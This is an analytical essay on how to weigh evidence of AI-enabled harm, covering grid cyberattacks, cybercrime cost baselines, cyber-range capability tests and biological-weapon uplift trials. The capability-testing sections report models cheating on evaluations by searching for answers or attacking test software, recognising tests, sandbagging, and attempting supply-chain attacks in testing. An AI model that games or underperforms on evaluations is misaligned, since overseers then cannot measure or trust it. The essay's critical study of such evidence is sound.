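The incidents that made news in the months after GovAI's report don't bring recorded harm much closer to the report's scenario. In August 2026, newspapers reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British generator for four days, according to Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026). The shutdown lasted much longer than the outage in Ukraine, but a generator can stop without causing a blackout because other plants can replace it. Washington Free Beacon's opinion piece *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* treats the attack as a serious warning but calls the plant relatively minor and the damage small.

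In September, attackers encrypted the office computers of a municipal utility in Landsberg, Germany. TD World's *Cyberattack on German Public Utility Highlights Broader Resiliency Landscape* (2026) reports that the electricity stayed on. An attack on Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025 also caused no known blackout. *GRID-MRI* (2026) bases its simulated attacks on that one.

A case of suspected physical sabotage is more informative about GovAI's limiting factor. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* reports that five power plant units in the Rhineland, with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts, went offline on September 1, 2026, and no consumers lost power. European operators run the grid so that it can survive the failure of any single element. Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian blackout expert, told the outlet that an attacker would have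 to disable several critical components in different regions at the same time, but that an unexpected fault at the wrong moment could still lead to a cascade.

Other outages looked like cyberattacks at first. On November 26, 2026, parts of Israel lost power for about 20 minutes. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relayed a newspaper report of a cyberattack but said the cause was unconfirmed. The Israel Electric Corporation blamed a short circuit, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). In the United States, a daylong Microsoft outage, a halt to all flights and technical outages at banks followed one another that month. Officials found no evidence that these events were connected or malicious, according to Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*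 (2026). Such statements are not conclusive, because a utility or government may prefer to blame its equipment, but an unexplained outage shouldn't be recorded as an attack.

In a war, damage from physical attacks can also be mistaken for the effect of a cyberattack. In December 2026, a pro-Russian group replaced the homepage of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda while much of the city had no power. Russian strikes on energy infrastructure had caused the outages (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

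### Precise claims can still be weak

A claim can specify a route to harm, a unit of harm, a date and a probability and still lack evidence. Centrii, a London firm, modeled cyberattacks on the large batteries that help balance electricity grids. It estimates a 92.1% chance that at least one such attack will affect a million people or more by 2031, or 61.4% if operators have to meet a security standard and hold regular drills. This claim includes all four parts, so it is much easier to check than Altman's answer.

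A 92.1% chance over five years implies a chance of about 40% a year. Nobody has carried out an attack of this kind yet, so the firm needs to explain why the annual chance is suddenly so high. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (2026) explains that the number comes from 10,000 runs of a simulation that assumes how often attackers succeed and how fast they improve. Using that many runs removes nearly all the random error but doesn't test those assumptions, and reporting the result to a decimal place suggests much more knowledge than anyone has.

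### How much cybercrime costs now

Claims about AI and crime need a different kind of record, because the harm comes from a very large number of small events. The useful baseline is the current annual cost of cybercrime. Published estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, so a writer could make the same AI effect look trivial or enormous by choosing a different estimate.

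Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates of global cybercrime damages for GovAI. Seven came from existing sources, and the researchers derived the other 20 from surveys, crime reports, cryptocurrency payments and similar data. They judged the methods against a formula that multiplies the number of potential victims of each type of crime by the share who become victims and by the average loss, then adds up the types. Most methods get at least one of these terms wrong.

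Crime reports miss most victims. The FBI's complaint center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, mainly from people in the United States. If victims report only 10% of losses, and losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world total is about $630 billion. If they report 90%, it is about $70 billion. The estimate therefore varies ninefold depending on the reporting rate, and it excludes the costs of repair and defense.

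Economic models can also overestimate harm. A 2018 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, contained three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The models behind the two lower figures added up what attackers could destroy or steal without including the chance that they would. One of these counted all assets, including cornfields. The third model took losses from about 900 recorded incidents, which were unusually severe, and applied them to whole industries. Its total would be about 22% of the world economy. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that RAND wasn't trying to measure actual yearly losses, so the fault lies mostly with people who quote the figures as if they were actual yearly losses.

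Security companies' figures also tend to be high. One vendor, eSentire, put the cost of cybercrime at $9.5 trillion for 2024 without publishing a method. A large number brings publicity to a company that sells protection, and outsiders can't correct a calculation they can't see. eSentire's figure is 19 times the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because such totals often include indirect costs, such as lost reputation and stolen designs, which Lukosiute and colleagues exclude as too hard to measure. But a vendor would have to show that indirect costs are large enough to explain the difference.

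### Building the $500 billion estimate

Lukosiute and colleagues based their estimate mainly on large surveys of people or firms about whether they have been victims, because these also include victims who never report a crime. They count online fraud as well as hacking.

For businesses, they used a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had a breach or attack. Of those, 16% suffered a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per firm surveyed. They tripled that figure to cover each firm's other incidents, multiplied it by 1.4 million British firms, and scaled it up to include the public sector and then the rest of the world. The result is a little under $180 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion.

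They acknowledge that the tripling is a guess. The total would be about $60 billion if each affected firm's only cost were its worst incident, and nearly $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks it sees in a year were as bad as the worst. They reasonably think the true total is nearer the low end, because most attacks do little harm.

The researchers estimated individuals' losses from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which implied an average yearly loss of $49 per person from six kinds of crime. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this and affected about 1% of respondents, so most of the estimate depends on the answers of roughly a hundred people. After adjusting for inflation and scaling up to include other kinds of crime and the rest of the world, the researchers arrived at about $200 billion. Their table lists the six crimes as 14% of cybercrime against individuals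 in 2024, but their calculation uses an older share of 30%. With 14%, the estimate would be about $445 billion.

The report added $100 billion for defense, about half of market research firms' estimates of global cybersecurity spending, assuming that the other half pays for responding to incidents. The total is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using the 14% share would raise the total to about $745 billion, which is still inside that interval. The report has not gone through formal peer review, and the British government warns against extrapolating its survey's cost figures. The report's estimate is still a better baseline than the vendors' numbers because readers can find and change each assumption.

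### What a small percentage adds

A baseline for cybercrime damage makes it possible to convert a claimed percentage increase from AI into dollars. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that AI would have to raise damage by 0.2% to add $1 billion a year, 2% to add $10 billion and 20% to add $100 billion, their threshold for catastrophic damage. These percentages are based on their central estimate of the baseline and would be different at either end of the interval.

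| Increase due to AI | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

AI would have to double the damage from cybercrime to add $100 billion if the baseline is at the low end, but raise it by only 10% if the baseline is at the high end. Doubling it would be a dramatic change, whereas criminals might manage a 10% increase just by using AI to write more convincing messages and send more of them. So two people who agree about how much AI helps criminals can still disagree about whether it adds more than $100 billion in damage, because they assume different baselines.

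### Why nobody would see the increase

The data are too poor to show a 20% rise, partly because the interval is wide and partly because the errors change from year to year. If every year's estimate were too low by half, the error would cancel out and the estimates would still show the rise.

If the share of losses that victims report to the FBI rises from 10% to 12%, reported losses grow by 20% even if actual losses don't change. If the share falls from 12% to 10% while actual losses grow by 20%, the reported total stays the same. Reported losses rose by about a third from 2023 to 2024, and nobody knows how much of that increase was due to AI.

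Surveys avoid the reporting problem but are too small. In the British survey, only about 150 firms had suffered a bad outcome. Most of them had small losses and a few had enormous ones, so the average is unstable. If the standard deviation is three times the average, which is plausible for losses like these, the sampling error on the difference between two yearly surveys is about 35% of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise, the government would need to survey more than 50,000 firms a year. It would then still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of new payment systems, economic changes and other causes.

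This makes the lack of a visible increase weak evidence that AI is doing no harm. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to have added 20% to cybercrime or nothing. If the figures would show no clear increase in 70% of cases with the AI effect and 80% of cases without it, a year without a clear increase should lower their estimate of the chance that AI has had this effect from 50% to only about 47%. A clear increase would be weak evidence that AI is doing harm, for the same reason.

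Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for earlier signs instead, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussions on criminal forums, and changes in how many workers fraud operations need. A panel of experts could then judge whether damage in each category of crime had probably risen by 20%. These signs would be easier to find than a change in the global total, but they mostly measure how much criminals use AI, and criminals who switch to AI because it is cheaper might not steal more than before.

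### Comparing the wrong totals

Harm that adds up over a year can cost as much as a single event and still be a very different problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, one expert argues that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed the study's "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. The comparison is consistent, since both figures are annual. But it would not show that AI has already caused a catastrophe in the sense of California's SB 53, which requires a single incident.

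Single cyber events have cost much less than a year of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues give about $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry, a 2017 outbreak of malicious software, and BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* gives more than $10 billion for NotPetya, another outbreak that year. An extra $100 billion lost to millions of frauds would be about ten times the cost of either, but banks, insurers and police could respond as the losses grew. A week-long power cut affecting 100 million people would leave no time for a gradual response. The fraud may still be the larger problem if it continues every year, and safety policies that cover only single events would miss it.

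Reported losses are also easy to confuse with total losses. Equifax, an American credit company, had $221.5 million in short-term costs after a data breach, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?*. Legal settlements then cost at least $575 million, and a court ordered security improvements costing at least $1 billion, so the early figure was about an eighth of the eventual total. First reports can also be too high, because victims usually report a loss when it happens and some get money back later. In one group of domestic business fraud cases, the FBI froze or recovered roughly 70% of the funds.

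### Gross and net harm

An estimate of how much AI adds to attacks is a gross figure that leaves out AI's use in defense. Defenders also use AI to find and repair weaknesses and to detect intruders, so the net change could be much smaller or even negative. Suppose AI lets criminals make 50% more attempts, and better defenses cut the success rate by 30%. Successful attacks would rise by 5%. If the $400 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues attribute to losses and repairs changed in proportion, the gross increase would be $200 billion and the net increase $20 billion.

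CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI will strengthen American cybersecurity only if government and industry act quickly to spread defensive tools. Large companies can buy these tools first, while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may have to wait. Total losses could then fall even as the least protected victims lose more, and a net figure for the whole world would not show this.

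The $500 billion estimate also counts spending on defense as damage. If companies doubled that spending, they would add $100 billion to the total even if every attack failed. Using the baseline to measure the effect of AI therefore requires looking at losses and defense spending separately.

### The record is not a ceiling

The largest past event is a good check on a claim about what attackers do now, but later attacks could exceed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017, so a maximum set at the 2017 figure would soon have been too low.

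The grid record is especially hard to interpret because it reflects what attackers have chosen to do as well as what they can do. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, though a senior energy official told McDonnell that the threat was escalating. Intruders who gain access but wait for a war to use it do not show up in a record of blackouts. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a Chinese state campaign, Volt Typhoon, that kept access to some American networks for up to five years before anyone discovered it.

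Attackers' tools are changing too. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research on this trend in October. Even so, a factor of 5,000 is a large gap, equal to a little over 12 doublings. Hackers would reach GovAI's $100 billion scenario in about 12 years if the largest attack they could carry out doubled in size every year, or in about four years if it doubled every four months.

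## What capability tests show about a threat

The largest attacks on record show what people have managed so far, but a new AI system might let them do more. Capability tests are the main evidence on whether it would, and each covers only part of what a real attack requires. A model that can describe a weakness in a program may be unable to exploit it, and one that can take over a test network may fail against a company with security staff on duty.

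### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how much of that route it covers.

| Evidence | What happens | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | a model answers exam questions | the model has the relevant knowledge | whether it can act on that knowledge |
| Single-skill tasks | a model does one technical job, such as finding a flaw in a program | it can do one step of an attack | whether it can combine steps |
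| Multi-step simulations | a model carries out a whole operation in an artificial setting | it can link the steps without help | whether it would work against real defenses |
| Trials with people | researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't | uplift for people like the participants | who would try, and whether harm would follow |
| Incidents | people misuse a system, or it acts harmfully, outside a test | harm of this kind can happen | how often it happens, and how much AI contributed |

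This ranking is by coverage, so a careful test near the top can be better evidence than a badly documented incident near the bottom. Investigators often can't tell how much an attacker relied on AI, and nobody hears about most failed attempts. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and the best-known ones concern biological weapons, which the next section covers.

Low scores on the simpler tests can be more informative than high ones, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a necessary step probably can't carry out the attack alone, while a model that has it may still fail for many other reasons.

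An open model can lag further behind closed models on whole operations than on single skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares GLM-5.2 with older closed models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. On single-skill tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulations, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

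The security firm Irregular also finds that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence. Tests of single tasks hide these failures, which would normally make a model look more dangerous than it is. Yet Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* concludes that such tests underestimate the risk.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's main multi-step test, called The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which attacks can do no damage. It represents a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to one part of it and has to work through 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps.

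In the cyber range, the model starts with access to the network, and the test ends before the point where a real attacker would steal data or demand a ransom. The network contains deliberate weaknesses and has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that a model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

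In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected the earlier scores. The last column of the table below gives the true success rates statistically compatible with each result.

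| Model | Released | Average steps | Full completions | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 (small budget) | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
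| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Some numbers differ between sources. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports two completions for GPT-5.5, the figure from AISI's first announcement, and Anterola and colleagues use it too. Anterola and colleagues also list 15 runs for Opus 4.5 and ten for GPT-5.3 Codex, but AISI gave only five runs of each model the full computing budget. They also pair the newer checkpoint's six completions with the average of 22 steps that AISI reported for the older one.

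The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed the full simulation by July 2026.

### The computing budget

AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit greatly affects the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so the Opus 4.5 runs that AISI stopped at 10 million provide almost no evidence of whether the model could have finished with a larger budget.

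If a model is still making progress when it reaches the limit, its score is only a lower bound. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that three of five models on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two were the oldest, which had got stuck early, and the newest, a Mythos checkpoint, which had leveled off at a high score. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, suggests that a plain score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, and that otherwise the measure must account for spending.

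A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most criminal groups could afford either, so the result of a test with a much smaller budget reflects the evaluator's spending limit rather than what an attacker could do.

### What ten runs can show

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, the model would have slightly more than a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and at 65% it would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. For six successes in ten, the interval is 26% to 88%.

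The results for the two Mythos checkpoints therefore don't establish that the newer one is better at this range. If the two were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes in their 20 runs at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. AISI does have other evidence of an improvement. The newer checkpoint completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the older one had never completed it.

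The longer trend is much clearer. If Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos checkpoint had the same success rate, a split as uneven as zero successes and six would occur about 1% of the time. The average number of steps completed also rose from 1.7 to 22 in less than two years. That average uses more of the data because it counts partial progress.

Failures also need careful interpretation. Anterola and colleagues give success rates below 5% for the models that never finished, but ten failures in a row are compatible with rates up to 31%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten runs in about 35% of such tests.

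Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards when the lower end of its exact interval is above zero, given a fixed budget and a number of runs chosen in advance. They want to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with one success in *n* runs, the lower bound is

1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

With one success in *n* runs, the lower bound is above zero for every *n*, though it falls from 0.25% for ten runs to 0.0025% for a thousand. With no successes it is zero. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and a single successful run is enough to meet it.

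Requiring safeguards after a single success can still be a sensible rule, because one genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack. But calculating the interval adds nothing to this rule, and the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 1% success rate would trigger the rule in about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could therefore argue for fewer runs.

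If the rule required the lower bound to exceed 5%, a model would have to succeed in at least three of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues prefer not to set such a threshold because someone would have to defend it. More runs would help with or without such a threshold. AISI would need a little over 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At the price of Opus 4.6, that would cost roughly $3,600 per checkpoint.

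### How tests overstate a threat

The most obvious problem with capability tests is that their targets may be easy. Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 cyber challenges, and the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the model poses a meaningful risk to real systems but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, but this does not show that well-protected organizations are two and a half times as likely to suffer an attack.

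The absence of defenders is a separate problem, because a model doesn't have to stay hidden. It can fail conspicuously and try again, whereas in a real network the first failure might alert someone. The Last Ones therefore doesn't test evasion. Irregular scored Astra at 52% for evasion and Sol at 51%, so the newer model was no better at it, despite being much better at attacking. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests, and AISI is building ranges that have them.

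Models can also get high scores from leaked answers. If a benchmark uses old software flaws, a model may have read about them in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 100% on one such benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Harder tasks may explain some of the 61-point drop, so it doesn't precisely measure how much the model remembered. RAND also saw one model build on progress that another had left in the target system, which could inflate a score if testers don't reset the system between runs.

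A model may also look for the answer during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not raised them. This is a reasonable precaution, though it could miss well-hidden cheating. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

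Testers often switch off safeguards. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times with internet access and without the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. AISI notes that the public does not get the models in this form. The results are a fair guide to what someone who stole the model could do, but they overstate what an ordinary customer could do. This difference mostly disappears for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

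### How tests understate a threat

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. A model gave a correct answer at some point on 1.71 times as many questions as it got right on the first try.

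That result also shows that elicitation can give a model more help than it would get in real use. Retrying added 25 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only nine when they did not. Someone who asks a model a hard question usually can't give it that feedback, because they don't know the answer. But a hacker can see whether an attack has worked, so such feedback is more realistic in cyber tests.

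Small token budgets cause some of the largest errors in capability tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10 a run. A later AISI analysis used the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For the best models, the horizon at 80% reliability was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, but so large an increase is hard to dismiss.

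A model could behave differently in a test than in use if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. AISI also found that an AI agent in one of the institute's test environments could identify AISI by name. These results show that models can often recognize a test, but not that they score lower when they do.

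A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a study AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to do this, and a second team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell them from models that weren't sandbagging. Because the underperformance was artificial, the study tests the detection methods and doesn't show that released models sandbag. But it weakens any safety claim that relies only on a low score.

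A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer show which is better. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single-skill tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that nearly saturated benchmarks made the two models look alike, even though newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

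These errors don't predictably cancel out. The Last Ones overstates the threat to a well-defended bank because it has no defenders, and it may understate what a model could do to a small firm with weak security because the budget stops at 100 million tokens. Whether to adjust the score up or down depends on which threat model it is supposed to inform.

### One scoring choice, three headlines

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup.

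| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model doing the same tasks. R&D World reports that the middle figure's confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

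All three rules have problems. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may only have preferred a shortcut, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it may not have been able to do. Discarding the runs throws away data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the ones where it didn't cheat.

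An honest headline would have been that the test failed to measure this model's time horizon. But a company could quote 270 hours to advertise the model or 11.3 hours to reassure a regulator, without inventing either figure. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although in this case METR was able to publish both the result and its doubts about it.

### How fast a finding of low capability expires

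A test that correctly finds a model too weak to be dangerous applies only to the version tested, with the tools and budget it was given. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower. A month later it reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it. The first report was right, but anyone who cited it in June as a limit on Mythos Preview would have been wrong.

If capability grows at a steady rate, the doubling calculation used earlier for grid attacks also gives the time until it reaches a dangerous level:

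months left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ current level)

METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, to be a low-risk improvement. Its estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. Suppose models became dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated from METR's data, later models would reach 16 hours in about 11 months, or in six to 15 months across the plausible range. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol already had a time horizon of 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring.

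The doubling time is uncertain too. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two leading models beat both trends. AISI does not know whether this acceleration will last. Its estimated trend for recent models was also about 60% steeper when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

A capability finding can become outdated even if no new model is released. When AISI raised the budget, the estimated horizon rose from two hours to 14, which equals about 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. Falling prices can have a similar effect because they let more people pay for long runs.

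Findings about who can access a capability also go out of date. AISI estimates that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that continues, a claim that only a few supervised customers can use a capability may hold for about half a year. However, AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

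Evidence that a model can do something lasts longer, since the model doesn't lose the ability. But the threat may still shrink, because defenders can fix the weaknesses the model exploited.

### Questions to ask about a score

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead people who use them to make decisions. All 26 benchmarks examined had a significant risk of misleading users in at least one respect. The researchers' scores for the benchmarks are partly subjective, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. Even so, a reader would find most of the problems in this section by asking a few questions.

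- Which steps of the route to harm did the test include, and which did it skip?
- How many runs did each model get, and what range of success rates is compatible with the result?
- What was the budget, and was the score still rising when the run stopped?
- Could the model have seen the answers in training or found them during the test?
- How did the testers score cheating, and did a person read the transcripts?
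- Did the target have defenders, and did failed attempts have any cost?
- Were the developer's safeguards on, and would they restrict the people in the threat model?
- How hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance?
- Did they look for signs that the model recognized the test or underperformed on purpose?
- Do the best models already score near the maximum?
- Which version did they test, on what date, and what have developers released since?
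- Who decided to publish the result, and did the developer have to approve it?

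## Trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

The best-known claim about AI and biological weapons is that AI lets people with little training cause mass casualties. In 2023 researchers ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with dangerous uses. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group. It therefore couldn't show whether a search engine would have done as well. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" (quoted in Righetti, 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). An article by Greg McKelvey, RAND president Jason Matheny and others says that the barriers "are falling apart" (quoted in Hiebert, *AI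 Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*).

To carry out a biological attack, a person needs knowledge of what to make and how, a workable plan, the manual skill to do the laboratory work, and access to materials. People often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about all of them. A newspaper investigation quoted in *how to solve ai biosecurity* found that chatbots had described making and using biological weapons in "lucid, bullet-pointed detail". This is evidence about knowledge, but it doesn't show that someone who read those answers could do the laboratory work. None of the trials below required participants to obtain materials in the real world.

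### Planning an attack

RAND's 2024 study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested models from the summer of 2023. RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The plans were also poor, and Righetti reports that the teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 out of 9. Anterola and colleagues list the result under GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so readers of their table could mistake it for evidence about a newer system than RAND tested.

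Amazon ran a much larger planning study on one of its unreleased models, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 139 people with a little training in biology took part in the biological section. Some planned with the model from the start, some had only the internet, and others made a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

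The study found no "material" uplift in biology. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. A smaller improvement, or one that appeared only in new plans, would also have counted as no material uplift. But the study did find uplift under the same rule in the radiological section, where the groups were slightly smaller, so it could detect a large effect. The radiological finding also went against Amazon's interest in a reassuring result, although the company says it fixed the problem before release.

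### Written tests of biological knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts score about 22%. Anterola and colleagues collected models' scores, which rise from about 30% for GPT-4o to 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5. Every model they list a score for beats the experts, yet those experts can do laboratory work. People clearly don't need a high score to do that work, and the test can't show how much a novice would gain from using a model.

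Anthropic's uplift trials come closer to this question because they compare people with and without a model. Participants using Claude Opus 4 produced protocols (written laboratory instructions) that scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group's. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors.

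The company published these ratios without confidence intervals, and the samples were small. If the comparison group averaged 30 points out of 100, a ratio of 1.82 would mean an average of about 55 with the model, and 1.97 would mean about 59. In a group of eight, one participant scoring 36 points higher would account for the whole difference between those two averages. Anterola and colleagues add that Opus 4.6 might have underperformed because it recognized the test, so neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of a trend. For Mythos Preview, they cite Anthropic's finding that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

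*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

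### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

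The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

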